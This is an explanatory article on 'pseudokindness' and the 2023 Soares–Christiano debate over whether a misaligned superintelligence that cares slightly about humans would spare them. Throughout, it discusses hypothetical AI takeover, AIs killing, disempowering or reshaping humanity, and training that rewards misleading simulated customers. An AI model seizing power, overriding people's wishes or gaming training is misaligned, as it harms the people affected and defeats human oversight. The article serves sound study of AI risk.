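# Pseudokindness: what it means to care about the preferences of weaker agents

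## What pseudokindness means and where the word comes from

Pseudokindness is a powerful agent's disposition to give some weight, perhaps very little, to satisfying the preferences of weaker agents that already exist. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) coined the word in 2023, during an argument about superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything). The question was whether humans would do well if such a system did not share their values but cared a tiny bit about what they want.

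Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thought there was a fair chance that humans would at least survive. Soares replied that "caring about what humans want" could mean many things, and that most of them would end badly for humans.

### The exchange of 2023

Both men were talking about misaligned AI. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) summarises the common usage of "alignment" as the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people prefer, value or intend. A misaligned system pursues something else. In a takeover, misaligned systems take effectively all power from humans, and what happens to people then depends on those systems' goals.

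In *But why would the AI kill us?*, the first of two posts, Soares considered an AI that is indifferent to people. He argued that it would kill everyone while gathering resources. It could use the biosphere as fuel, and the Earth would freeze anyway once the AI enclosed the sun or pulled it apart. The AI would also have a motive for getting rid of humans in particular, since they might build a rival superintelligence. Soares waited until the end to address readers who expect the AI to care a little. He answered that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

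Christiano commented that Soares had left out the important part. He argued that a superintelligence would give up so little by sparing humanity that even a faint preference, for human survival or against it, would outweigh whatever the AI could gain by using people as raw material. Soares replied that he had meant only to explain what an indifferent AI would do.

The second post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, contains a parable. Human travellers meet the drones of an ant queen, who would gladly murder them for their resources but find them too powerful. The humans ask whether it isn't in the nature of sentient life to respect other sentient life, and the drones say no, "that's a you thing". Humans may want everyone, aliens included, to get what they want. Soares's point was that this wish, though broad and generous, is still a human one, and a different kind of mind need not share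 it. Christiano called the literal claim trivially true, but he objected to the impression he thought the post gave, that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

The word comes from the comments under that second post. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024), a later forum post, reprints most of them with the speakers' names. Christiano had been calling the disposition "kindness", though he admitted it wasn't a great term. Soares substituted "pseudokindness" because he thought the ordinary word brought too much baggage. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued with Christiano for several rounds before they both noticed that the everyday meaning of "kindness" had been misleading Habryka. Christiano conceded that he "could have just used a made up word".

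### Christiano's definition and its limits

Christiano wanted to talk about care for "whatever weak agents happen to actually exist". A weak agent is a being that has preferences but too little power to make a stronger one respect them. Using cows as his example, he had in mind people who want the actual cows to get what they want, who try to understand what that is, and who avoid doing anything the cows would find perverse if they understood it. Someone who merely likes the look of cows, by contrast, would be better satisfied by highly optimised cow-shaped objects. People still kill cows when doing so meaningfully serves some other goal, but he thought they would not kill them for arbitrarily insignificant reasons.

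The definition covers only existing agents, which excludes beings the AI might create instead. Habryka later based an objection on that possibility. The agents must also be weak, so an AI that spares people because they can bargain or retaliate does not qualify. For much the same reason, Christiano set aside acausal trade, a proposed kind of bargain in which the parties never communicate and each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. He thought such trade very relevant to whether an AI would kill everyone, but an AI that spares people as part of a deal is not being kind in his sense.

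The caring he meant would also be limited to "a trivial effort to make life good for a weak species", with no large sacrifice. He did not address spite, and a trace of pseudokindness would not protect people from an AI that disliked them or had firm plans for the Earth that left no room for them. He claimed only that a mind is unlikely to be completely indifferent, so predictions should not start from that assumption.

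Christiano suggested several rough ways to measure such a small disposition. One is the share of its resources an agent would devote to helping weak agents get what they want. Another is how heavily it weighs that aim against its others. A third treats a mind as an economy of many sub-agents and measures what fraction of them are kind. These measures can give different results, since an agent may give an aim a little weight and still never devote any resources to it.

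Soares added the metric prefixes, which indicate the share of resources. A micro-pseudokind agent devotes about a millionth of its resources to satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents, a nano-pseudokind agent about a billionth and a pico-pseudokind agent about a trillionth. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year for the whole species. At that rate, a billionth is $100,000 and a millionth is $100 million. He believed that people already spend far more than a millionth on the preferences of weak agents, with only a small part of that going to cows.

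A trillionth of a superintelligence's resources could be worth much more than $100. *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to the 2025 book that Soares wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, estimates that a disaster on Earth could affect at most a few billion galaxies. If a galaxy has roughly a hundred billion stars, a trillionth of three billion galaxies is 300 million stars. Christiano still thought the difference between a trillionth and a billionth mattered. At a trillionth, he took seriously the possibility that an AI would let people's bodies die and keep only a record of their brains to run later, but at a billionth he did not think anyone would have to die.

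Neither Christiano nor Soares thought this made AI takeover acceptable. Christiano thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and that handing over control would probably be a mistake even if nobody died. Soares cared most about losing the rest of the reachable universe, which would happen even if humanity kept a small corner of it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes such an outcome, in which people survive with fairly meagre resources but no other limit on their quality of life, and the AIs own almost everything else.

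Soares also granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on the preferences of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", there was a decent chance that people now alive would have an enjoyable future, but he doubted that an AI would spend them in that way.

### What it can mean to satisfy a preference

Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices suggest they want. The two often differ. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences emerge from behaviour under real constraints and trade-offs. A smoker can sincerely say he wants to quit and still buy a packet every morning. Anyone trying to satisfy his preferences has to decide which kind to go by.

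The choice makes a practical difference even with present systems. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing two ways of telling an AI agent what one wants: describing it in writing, or making choices from which the AI can infer it. The choices conveyed people's preferences more accurately, apparently because people had trouble putting them into words. Many did not realise this and delegated their decisions to the agent that relied on their written description.

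Idealised preferences, a further kind, are what a person would want if they were better informed and had thought carefully. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), calls them informed preferences and notes that they might remove many errors that come from ignorance and poor reasoning. But nobody can observe them, so a helper has to correct the preferences it does observe, and different methods of correction will give different results.

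*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) uses the example of Fred, who wants a diamond, to illustrate the gap between what people ask for and what they want. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses that it is in box A, so he chooses and asks for box A. Giving him box A does not help him, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this informed wish Fred's volition, and calls working it out extrapolation. People do this all the time on a small scale. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so one brings the lemonade.

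Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal to have a superintelligence do this for all of humanity. The AI would model each person and work out what they would want if they knew more, had more time and ability to think, and had more of the character they would like to have. It would then act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, it should prevent people from being turned into paperclips if nearly everyone would still object to that, but let people choose their own pizza toppings if their wishes would still differ.

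Such a procedure could produce results far from what the people it began with want now. Yudkowsky therefore distinguished volitions by their distance from a person's present self. A person would accept some as soon as someone explained them, would need a long education to accept others, and could not currently understand the most distant. He wanted an AI to heed a distant warning much more readily than a distant instruction to do something specific. He was equally wary of following requests too literally. He thought that giving Fred a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous, but grants it if Fred insists, was hardly different morally from shooting Fred.

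CEV outlines a goal but not a worked-out method for reaching it, and Arbital describes it as far too hard a target for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligence. In the debate over pseudokindness, it serves as a standard for careful help. Soares gave CEV, "or whatever it should be repaired into", as an example of satisfying human preferences correctly.

The phrase "satisfy their preferences" could refer to any of these options. *Constructive Alignment* observes that if preferences operate at several layers, it is unclear which layer should have authority. A helper needs a specification that states whose preferences to satisfy, which kind, as of when, and by what means. Two agents with different specifications could each devote a trillionth of their resources to human preferences and produce futures that have almost nothing in common.

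### Three questions in one

The question of whether a slightly caring AI would be good for people is really several questions, which forum arguments often run together:

1. Would a misaligned AI care about the preferences of existing people at all?
2. Would it care in a way that those people would endorse on reflection, that is, still approve of after learning the facts and thinking the matter through?
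3. Would such slight caring lead it to spend anything on them?

Christiano's hope needs a favourable answer to all of these questions. He appeals to humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, to argue about whether an AI would care at all, and his estimates of how few resources human survival would take bear on whether it would use any on us. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky is almost certain that an AI would not care even to the extent of a trillionth. Habryka doubted that the caring would last. He found it plausible, though unlikely, that an AI near the human level would have something like kindness, but expected the concept to break down as the AI grew more powerful and thought longer. People who want strong agents to leave weaker ones alone are specifying how the strong should treat the weak, in a way they hope the weak could endorse without anyone having to extrapolate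 their volition. The forecast of permanent disempowerment depends mostly on whether an AI would give humans any resources, since even a slight regard for their welfare is supposed to be enough when they need so little.

Soares had doubts on every point, but his distinctive argument was about endorsement, where he and Christiano disagreed most. He gave some ground on whether an AI would care at all. He found it much easier to believe that most minds people could build would care about weak agents' preferences "in some sense" than that they would care about extrapolated volition. By the end, he had moved somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep people and warp them in some direction of its own rather than kill them. He did not contest Christiano's figures for the resources an AI would need to spare humanity. He guessed that their remaining disagreement was about the "intuitively-reasonable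 manner" in which humans supposedly help other creatures. Christiano thought this manner was quite ordinary and meant respecting the creatures' autonomy and stopping when they object, while Soares thought it was a small target that an AI would probably miss.

They also judged the help by different standards. Christiano asked whether it would produce something the recipients consider as bad as death, while Soares asked whether things would go well by the recipients' own values, as extrapolated before the help began. An outcome could pass Christiano's test and fail Soares's if a population lived on in safety and comfort, agreed to each change the AI offered, and became something its first members would have refused.

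## The view that a little kindness is likely and would be enough

Christiano argued from the example of humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. He estimated that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to the preferences of weak agents, although nobody designed them to. Factory farming makes that estimate contestable. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources, or none. Such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans, and he asked what made humans so unusual that anyone should expect a gap that large.

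One example of kindness can't show that AI will be kind, but Christiano thought it made great confidence in the opposite hard to justify. In the comments under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Soares paraphrased this argument with numbers. Having seen kindness arise once, one might start with a 50% chance that it will arise again. Arguments about the peculiarities of human development might lower that to 10%, but not to 0.1%. Christiano himself had written elsewhere that he could see going as low as a 50% chance that an AI would care a little about humans, for or against them, but not as low as 10%.

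One commenter doubted the human example. They loathed factory farming, would have spent a large part of their own money to end it, and wished chickens well, but would not have minded a future without chickens. That attitude is compatible with pseudokindness towards the chickens now alive, but it suggests how little pseudokindness might guarantee. An AI that felt the same way about humans could let everyone now alive finish their lives and see no reason for there to be any more people, unless it also gave weight to their wish for descendants.

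### Why a trace might be easy to get

Human preferences are messy and vary between people and within each person. Christiano thought that the messier a mind's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind, because a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances to include a kind one.

Suppose a mind's preferences consist of *n* components of equal weight, and each has an independent probability *p* of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a thousand components and a one-in-a-thousand chance for each, that comes to about 63%. A single kind component would control a thousandth of the mind's resources, a billion times more than a trillionth. But if either all the components are kind or none are, the chance drops to one in a thousand. Nobody knows the right numbers for an AI, and since a single training process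 shapes all of its preferences, the components could be strongly correlated.

Selection would do little to remove such a small amount of kindness, because an organism or an AI that devotes a trillionth of its effort to others is at almost no disadvantage against a rival that devotes none. For the same reason, selection for kindness can't explain why a mind would have such a small amount. Christiano concluded that whether a mind has it depends mostly on accidents of how the mind forms and on inductive biases, meaning the tendency of a learning process to arrive at some solutions rather than others that would work equally well.

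The same reasoning seems to apply to nastier preferences. A commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of pleasure in its enemies' suffering, or in exercising arbitrary power. Christiano replied that spite brings an AI no benefit during training, so the pressure to develop it is far weaker than it was in human evolution. He expected any threats an AI made to be calculated rather than instinctive. The commenter suggested that spite might still arise from training several AIs against one another, or from a clumsy attempt to teach a sense of justice.

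Christiano's reply is slightly in tension with his argument from messiness, because if a trace of kindness can appear without any selection for it, so can a trace of spite. He can still argue that training gives an AI some push towards being kind to people and no obvious push towards hating them.

### The objections Christiano answered

One objection he expected was that AI won't be kind because nobody knows how to align it. He thought this irrelevant, since nobody was trying to make humans kind either.

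A more serious charge is that Christiano was committing the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who shoots at a barn and then draws a target around the hole. Every evolved species might suppose that its own quirks are common among minds, and all of them might be wrong. Christiano accepted that this would be a good reply to someone who argued that AI will probably like art because humans do, since people ask about art only because they happen to like it. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it or be kind to it, whatever its own tastes were. Humans didn't choose the question because of a human quirk, so their answer is an unbiased sample, though of only one species.

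This seems right about whether a strong mind will spare a weak one, though less clearly right about any detailed idea of what kindness involves. Soares could see the defence working for an AI that grants people's wishes within a budget, but he was much more sceptical that it worked for one that does right by them in a way they would find reasonable.

Other objections hold that human kindness may be only a misfiring of the care that people evolved for their relatives, or of their attachment to babies. Christiano answered that developers also select AI systems, for doing things people like and for appearing kind. He saw no reason to expect in advance that evolution would be more likely than this selection to produce general kindness. If anything, he thought, humans had stronger incentives to be unkind than AI systems do.

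Another explanation is that a genome is far too small to specify a brain in detail, so evolution may have produced a crude general warmth where a more discriminating instinct would have spread the genes better. Christiano replied that machine-learning systems are imperfect in their own ways, and that he had never seen a persuasive argument that one sort of imperfection leads to kindness and the other doesn't. He also pointed out that people can tell kin from strangers and the powerful from the weak, yet care a little about all of them, so crude instincts can't be the whole explanation.

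Yudkowsky and Soares later gave a fuller version of the argument in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The human genome has 3 billion bases, or about 750 megabytes, which is too small to hold a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors also had to look trustworthy before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe, and making some of them actually trustworthy was a simple way to achieve that. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts billions of parameters directly. It can store a vast number of separate patterns of friendly conversation in them, so real friendliness is less necessary for producing those patterns.

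This is the kind of difference between the two processes that Christiano had found missing, but it is one of degree, since Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions. Their argument makes it less likely that friendliness is the main cause of an AI's friendly behaviour. It doesn't seem able to show that an AI has no friendliness at all, not even as a trillionth of what it wants.

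Some people hold that kindness must be rare among possible minds, and that the single observation of kindness in humans shouldn't shift this belief much. Christiano considered the belief a poorly grounded guess about which minds a learning process tends to produce, and he trusted it less than the observation. A stronger version of the argument treats kindness as an arbitrary goal, like wanting to fill the universe with squiggles. On this view, so many such goals are possible that each should account for far less than a trillionth of a typical mind's preferences. Christiano answered that by this reasoning humans would almost certainly lack kindness too, but humans do have some kindness.

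He later raised another objection himself, which is that human kindness may come mostly from moral norms that cultures accumulated over a long time, and AI systems will have no comparable history. He answered that people are evidently kind to beings who took no part in that history. Anyone who wants to be confident about AI on these grounds would need a much more detailed account of how minds and cultures produce kindness.

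### Whether human kindness was an accident

Soares has argued that niceness is unnatural, in answer to people who hoped that an AI trained among other agents, and rewarded for treating them well, would come to care about others much as humans do. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and so have more children. But Soares argued that a mind can win allies without kindness, by building a record of honesty, letting others inspect its reasoning, or merging with them. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, another page of the book's supplement, compares this to how submarines move through water without swimming.

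Even minds that adopt some of their allies' goals could differ in how many they adopt, how long they stay patient, and which kinds of cheating they watch for. In humans, these details depended on their ancestral environment and how their brains work. Soares expected the details to turn out differently in a very different mind, which would end up with something people wouldn't recognise as niceness. He also thought that whatever niceness an AI had might disappear once it began to examine its own goals.

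Empathy is an example of what he had in mind. *Human Values Are Contingent*, also from the supplement, discusses why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that early humans needed to predict one another and, because their brains were similar, could do so by imagining being the other person. They suggest that this imagining wasn't fully separate from people's own feelings, so they felt some of the other person's pain. An AI has no toes and no humanlike brain to use as a template, so it has to learn a model of humans from scratch, as something unlike itself.

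Soares was answering people who hoped an AI would be a trustworthy partner, and much of this counts against relying on that. It counts less against an AI caring a little. A mind could win most of its allies through honest dealing, feel nothing when they stub their toes, and still give a trillionth of its resources to what they want.

Yudkowsky had a longer list of contingencies. In Christiano's summary, humans needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours or kinship. They tended to live near their allies and used empathy to understand one another. They came to believe in religion and objective morality for accidental reasons, and evolution changed them little after they became intelligent. Christiano took Yudkowsky to conclude that aliens had perhaps a 5% chance of being nice and AI systems had almost no chance. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds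 It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They still think such care is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI trained to predict human text and solve synthetic problems.

Christiano objected that Yudkowsky gave no reason to think these circumstances were unusually favourable to kindness. He thought the items on the list looked more like separate contributions to a total than like conditions that all had to hold. A species that lacked some of them would probably have others, and the more contributions there were, the more the differences would average out. If kindness instead required ten conditions, each with an even chance of holding for a given species, only about one species in a thousand would be kind. Christiano thought it wildly implausible to call kindness "super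 weird" after listing five independent ways it could arise.

The supplement gives one historical example in which each condition looks more like a necessary step. Yudkowsky and Soares think the belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing in heaven played a real part in the decline of slavery. They doubt that humanity would have reached universal moral concern by just any route. But this example concerns equal regard for everyone, which is far more than Christiano's argument needs. They also say that humanity's route was surely not the only one.

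Christiano listed similar causes for kindness in AI. Being kind to humans is a very good strategy for a system in training, the system learns by closely imitating humans, who are known to be kind, and people strongly expect it to seem kind. Yudkowsky expected pressures like these to produce odd substitutes for kindness, much as the evolutionary pressures on humans to eat well and reproduce led to ice cream and condoms. Christiano noted that weaker pressures of the same sort had left humans with some actual kindness, even well outside the conditions in which they evolved. He would accept a chance of around 50% or somewhat lower that AI would end up with some kindness too, but said a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

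*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, lends him some support. It compares training an AI to breeding dogs, because developers, like breeders, choose both the environment and the behaviour they reward. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and less of the stress hormone cortisol, and they release a lot of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, in response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent ought to be more efficient than breeding because it corrects each parameter directly, while a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. Large models also already contain detailed concepts of what is good for people.

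The essay acknowledges that an agent can have a concept without being moved by it. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this by noting that nobody needs to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. A superintelligent dog also might not be good for its owner. The essay imagines such dogs replacing humans with ideal owners who love them and play with them more than any human could. Breeding can evidently make an animal attached to people, but it might be attached to a type that existing people fit rather badly.

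### Training that continues after an AI is smart

One of Yudkowsky's arguments did impress Christiano. Humans became kind while they were still fairly dumb, and evolution has had little time to change them since. If it had kept shaping them as they grew smarter, they would eventually have become less kind, because a creature that can work out when cooperation benefits it doesn't need affection to cooperate. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it gets smarter, and the later training could remove whatever kindness it picked up earlier.

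Christiano accepted that further training removes kindness, but only if kindness puts the system at a disadvantage in the training itself. He agreed that an AI trained for long enough on cases where kindness is a significant liability would eventually stop being kind. He had persuaded one commenter that kind aliens were somewhat likelier than 5%, but the commenter still thought kind AI was unlikely, largely because of the argument about further training. The commenter also suspected that AI systems might become powerful enough to take over before they valued kindness at all.

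It isn't clear how often the condition holds. An AI that would one day give up a trillionth of its resources loses almost nothing by doing so, so there is little pressure in training to remove the disposition. But the same disposition could be a greater disadvantage during training than it ever would be afterwards. For instance, if it makes an AI hesitate to mislead a simulated customer, and misleading the customer earns a higher score, each such exercise will tend to weaken the disposition. So much depends on what developers train their systems to do, which can't be determined in advance from the human example or any general theory of minds.

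### Asking the beneficiaries

Soares worried less about whether an AI would care than about how it would care. Christiano took him and Habryka to be implying something strange about humans as well: if people spent a billionth of their resources on helping fish, the fish might find the future people had made for them as objectionable as being murdered.

In his view, ordinary helpers don't behave like that, and they try something else if the creatures they are trying to help really dislike the plan. Most people would consult the beneficiaries, "observe they don't want to be murdered, and so ...", he wrote in the comments under Soares's post. He allowed that some utilitarians, who hold that one should bring about as much well-being as possible, might unreflectively "help" people in a way that most of those people considered as bad as murder, but he thought this was peculiar to utilitarians.

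Christiano illustrated this with a scenario in which humans are the stronger party. They are on their way to a weaker species that is very alien to them but can communicate clearly and has preferences about as coherent as ours. Humans have no reason to kill these creatures, who are debating what will happen. One of them points out that humans gain nothing by murdering them and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice, so perhaps humans will let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another is certain that humans will have strong opinions about what the creatures' society should look like and will transform it in a way that is about as bad as murder.

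Christiano clearly expected his readers to find the first speaker more sensible. Unlike fish, the creatures in the story can say what they think of a plan, so a human who remakes their society against their will can't plead ignorance. He also insisted that he was talking here about humans, not the minds people might build. The story is meant to show that a helper can avoid catastrophe without caring in an extremely precise way. It gives no independent reason to think that an AI would resemble the human helpers, so he still needs to infer that from the human case.

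Christiano wrote that in practice, respecting someone's preferences often involves autonomy, self-determination and what they want in their current situation. None of this requires extrapolating anyone's volition. A helper can achieve a lot by making an offer and accepting a refusal. The wish to stay alive is also unusually easy to detect. For most people, what they say, what they do and what they would want if better informed all indicate that they want to live, even if these diverge on other subjects. One commenter similarly argued that almost any measure of human desires should detect such a simple and deep-rooted goal. Another thought that "doing right by" a person just means doing what that person would mean by the phrase, and that anyone afraid of getting it wrong could leave them alone.

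Consultation protects people better against a single drastic step they can see coming than against a long series of small steps they approve one by one, which is the case Soares's reply concentrated on. It also works only if the helper treats a refusal as a reason to stop. An AI might care about people's preferences but still weigh their objections against other considerations, or treat them as mistakes it could correct. Christiano's ordinary helper has both a little kindness and the habit of listening, and he expected the two to go together more often than Soares did.

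### What the 50% estimate rests on

Christiano put the chance of mass death after a takeover at about 50%, and pseudokindness was not his only reason for thinking most people might survive. In a separate list of estimates, he gave a 22% chance of a takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of one, which is the same proportion. He asked readers to treat such numbers as having half a significant figure, since he might say 50% on one day and 33% or 66% on another.

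Christiano thought indifference explained only a small share of the half of outcomes in which people die. He thought it more likely that AI systems at war with one another would wreck the human habitat while racing for resources, or that fairly weak systems would kill many people to win control. He also allowed for an AI that disliked humans, had its own plans for the Earth, or was in too much of a hurry to spare it. He could therefore believe that complete indifference was unlikely and still think the danger of mass death was high.

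He said that the half in which most people survive depended mainly on AI systems caring a little about humans, for whatever reason. The reasons he found plausible included common-sense morality, messy values, and acausal trade and related arguments for cooperating with distant agents. He thought the arguments for cooperation mattered more than caring about people for their own sake, as far as the two could be separated. Refuting everything he inferred from human kindness would therefore remove the less important part of his grounds for expecting people to survive.

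The commenter who had asked about spite worried that readers would hear "50% death" and imagine a small utopia in the remaining cases. A selfish reader might prefer an even chance of a very long and happy life to holding AI back and dying of old age. Christiano answered that he had explicitly mentioned the loss of control over the future. He thought that losing control with a 50% chance of death was about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance, and that in practice this difference mattered far less than whether people believed any of it could happen. He objected to the higher figure because he thought it was wrong, and because people who insisted on it kept getting into arguments where they looked unreasonable.

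## The view that most ways of caring about preferences end badly

Soares could accept Christiano's claim that an AI would probably care a little about what people want and still expect people to fare badly, because he thought the AI would probably care in a way that they would never choose. He thought a superintelligence could work out exactly how humans would like it to treat them, but would act on that knowledge only if its own kind of caring happened to match what they wanted.

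### What the definition leaves open

An AI that wants to satisfy the preferences of existing weak agents needs a rule for what counts as an agent. Humans presumably count, but the definition doesn't settle whether insects or embryos do. Even humans fit the word imperfectly. One commenter on the dispute noted that people sometimes pursue goals in a calculating way and sometimes behave more like a collection of separate urges, so an AI could identify the agent within a person in several ways.

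The AI must also choose among each person's stated, revealed and idealised preferences. Soares added to this list the poorly considered preferences of people who haven't thought much about philosophy, and he thought coherent extrapolated volition looked like a narrow target compared with the others.

People's preferences change, so an AI that cares about them also needs to settle which point in time counts. It might go by what people wanted when its training data ended, what they want at each moment, or what they will want later. The commenter who doubted that humans are tidy agents gave an extreme example, in which an AI that cared only about people's momentary states of mind might fill the universe with copies of those states, frozen in bliss.

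An AI could also act on people's preferences in many ways. It could grant wishes, hand over resources, run a society on people's behalf or leave them alone, and it would have other options that nobody has thought of. Vincent Conitzer explores this difficulty by imagining that ants had somehow been able to align humans with ants' interests. Humans can do things that no ant could have imagined, such as building motorways, and an ant's concepts fit those things awkwardly at best. An ant might have asked for food and an undisturbed nest, but it could hardly have specified anything about motorways.

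People also disagree, so the AI has to weigh their preferences against one another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists four linked theses, and most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. One of the four is that an AI serving several people should maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences. But there are many ways to aggregate preferences. If six people mildly want a festival in the valley and four desperately want quiet, a majority vote leads to the festival, adding up the strength of their feelings may lead to quiet, and dividing the valley into ten equal plots allows some of each.

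### Seven ways of caring a little

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe seven ways an AI might fill these gaps. They suppose for the sake of argument that, along with countless other things, an AI wants "free people getting what they want", and that it devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to this. They doubt that even this much would happen, and suspect that picking up preferences from all sorts of ideas is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past.

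In one case, the AI grants any human's wish, within a small budget of matter and energy and with no safeguards. Humanity ends the first time somebody wishes for its destruction, because the AI provides the means and lets one person's wish override everyone else's wish to live. Even if each of eight billion people independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of making that wish, the chance that nobody would make it is about one in 3,000.

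An AI could prevent this by separating people and granting their wishes individually. They could no longer kill one another, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect all but the most cautious and thoughtful to ruin their own minds or lives. Soares described a similar outcome in 2023, in which a pico-pseudokind AI grants people's wishes and only the most careful and conscientious survive. Separating people removes the conflict between them, but the AI still grants wishes whether or not the wishers understand them.

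Another AI builds a small habitable world and fulfils all of people's apparent preferences, including those for spite and vengeance. People might have outgrown these or learned to handle them, but instead the world fills with cruelty toward whoever others want to hurt. The problem is which preferences the AI chose to satisfy. A different AI takes people's values from the wrong date. It governs humanity for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, when AI training began in earnest. The people of the 2020s might be fairly content with that, but their descendants would be stuck with those values however much wiser they became.

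An AI could also let people grow and change while steering them towards its own odd preferences, then satisfy whatever preferences they ended up with. This would harm the people it started with, who would have hated what they were becoming, although by the end there may be nobody left who minds.

If an AI decides that all animals are people, more or less equally, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Humans would get little because there are so few of them. If there were a billion nematodes for every human, and each nematode mattered a thousandth as much as a human, humans would have about a millionth of the total weight. They would get a millionth of a budget that was already only a millionth or a billionth of the AI's resources.

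In the last case the AI decides it can't spare much matter for humans, so it digitises their brains, puts them in a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first people to master that environment become permanent dictators over everyone else. The AI harms nobody after the move, but it has taken people out of a world with many centres of power and chosen not to intervene in the conflicts that follow.

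Yudkowsky and Soares call these examples, not predictions. They expect that no AI will start down this path, and that if one did, the route would be much weirder.

Some of the cases damage Christiano's position more than others. The ordinary helper he described, who asks the beneficiaries and stops if they object, would never hand out unguarded wishes or force everyone into a simulation, because most people would refuse both once they understood the offer. Asking helps less when the AI asks the wrong party, as it does with the nematodes and with the values of the 2020s, and it doesn't help at all when the AI has shaped the answer. Most of the cases also don't end with everybody dead. The authors conclude that very few ways of caring a little lead to a "wonderful future", which is a far higher standard than Christiano's, and the cases support that conclusion much better than they support an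 expectation of extinction.

The supplement also argues that people don't readily think of these cases because they mostly deal with other humans, who share many of their values without being told. Yudkowsky made the same point years earlier in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which imagines a machine that brings about whichever future best fits a stated description. A human asked to get someone's elderly mother out of a burning building might help or might pretend not to hear, but wouldn't think to blow the building up. The request sounds safe because people never consider the plans they would find appalling.

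### Distortion by the AI's other preferences

An AI could settle on a good specification and still not carry it out, because it would want other things as well. Soares illustrated this with fish in the comments under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He wrote that he might pay $5 to have the preferences of all fish satisfied, but that he would rather spend the same $5 satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to "ascend" and learn the meaning of friendship. He also imagined humans meeting a young alien species, and guessed that they would influence its development by teaching it about friendship, rather than fulfil its existing desires or leave it to mature. He anticipated the reply that, if it took few enough resources, humans might copy the whole civilisation and take a different option with each copy, but he was sceptical of this.

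An agent can value something and still devote no resources to it. If a similar option would use the same resources and the agent values it more, the agent will choose that option instead. This holds even when the amount is only a trillionth of the agent's resources, which may seem too little to be worth withholding.

Slight caring is especially easy to outweigh. Suppose an AI ranks outcomes by (1 − ε)*O* + ε*K*, where *K* measures how far existing people get what they want, *O* measures everything else the AI values, and ε is one trillionth. If the AI leaves people as they are, *K* is 1. If some alteration to them would lower *K* to one half but raise *O* by a small amount δ, the AI makes it whenever δ is more than about half a trillionth. Christiano hopes that sparing people would take so few resources that a trace of caring would be enough to save them, but a similarly slight interest in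 having people be different would be enough for the AI to change them.

By the same calculation, the argument fails if nothing else the AI values depends on what people are like, because δ is then zero and the AI leaves them as they are. The result may also depend on how the mind works. One of Christiano's measures treated a mind as an economy of sub-agents, some of them kind. If the kind ones controlled their own trillionth of the resources, the others would have to persuade or compensate them before altering anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI's preferences to be separate in this way. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes an AI that has all human values at a low weight from an AI that has only some of them. The first might give people a small good future once its other wants were satisfied, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect something more like the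 second.

Their main example is conservation. People who want to preserve nature would probably edit it if they could, removing the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony. If people kept the insect larvae that chew through living flesh, they might at least want the larvae to administer an anaesthetic. An AI with a drive resembling conservationism could similarly preserve an edited version of humanity that it found more palatable. *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, another page of the supplement, makes a related point about filial responsibility. An AI could care deeply about its creators without valuing their subjective experience.

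Humans who think like this are easy to find. One person in the 2023 discussion insisted that they respected the preferences of weak agents, even bacteria, and explained that all bacteria should go vegan. The commenter who imagined frozen bliss described a man who loves his country's culture but, given the power to rewrite every detail of it, might produce something that others who love it would find abhorrent. The commenter did note an exception, that most people wouldn't take their friends apart and reassemble them to suit their own tastes. He attributed this to long cultural pressure on how humans care for one another, and he didn't expect AI training to supply anything as thorough.

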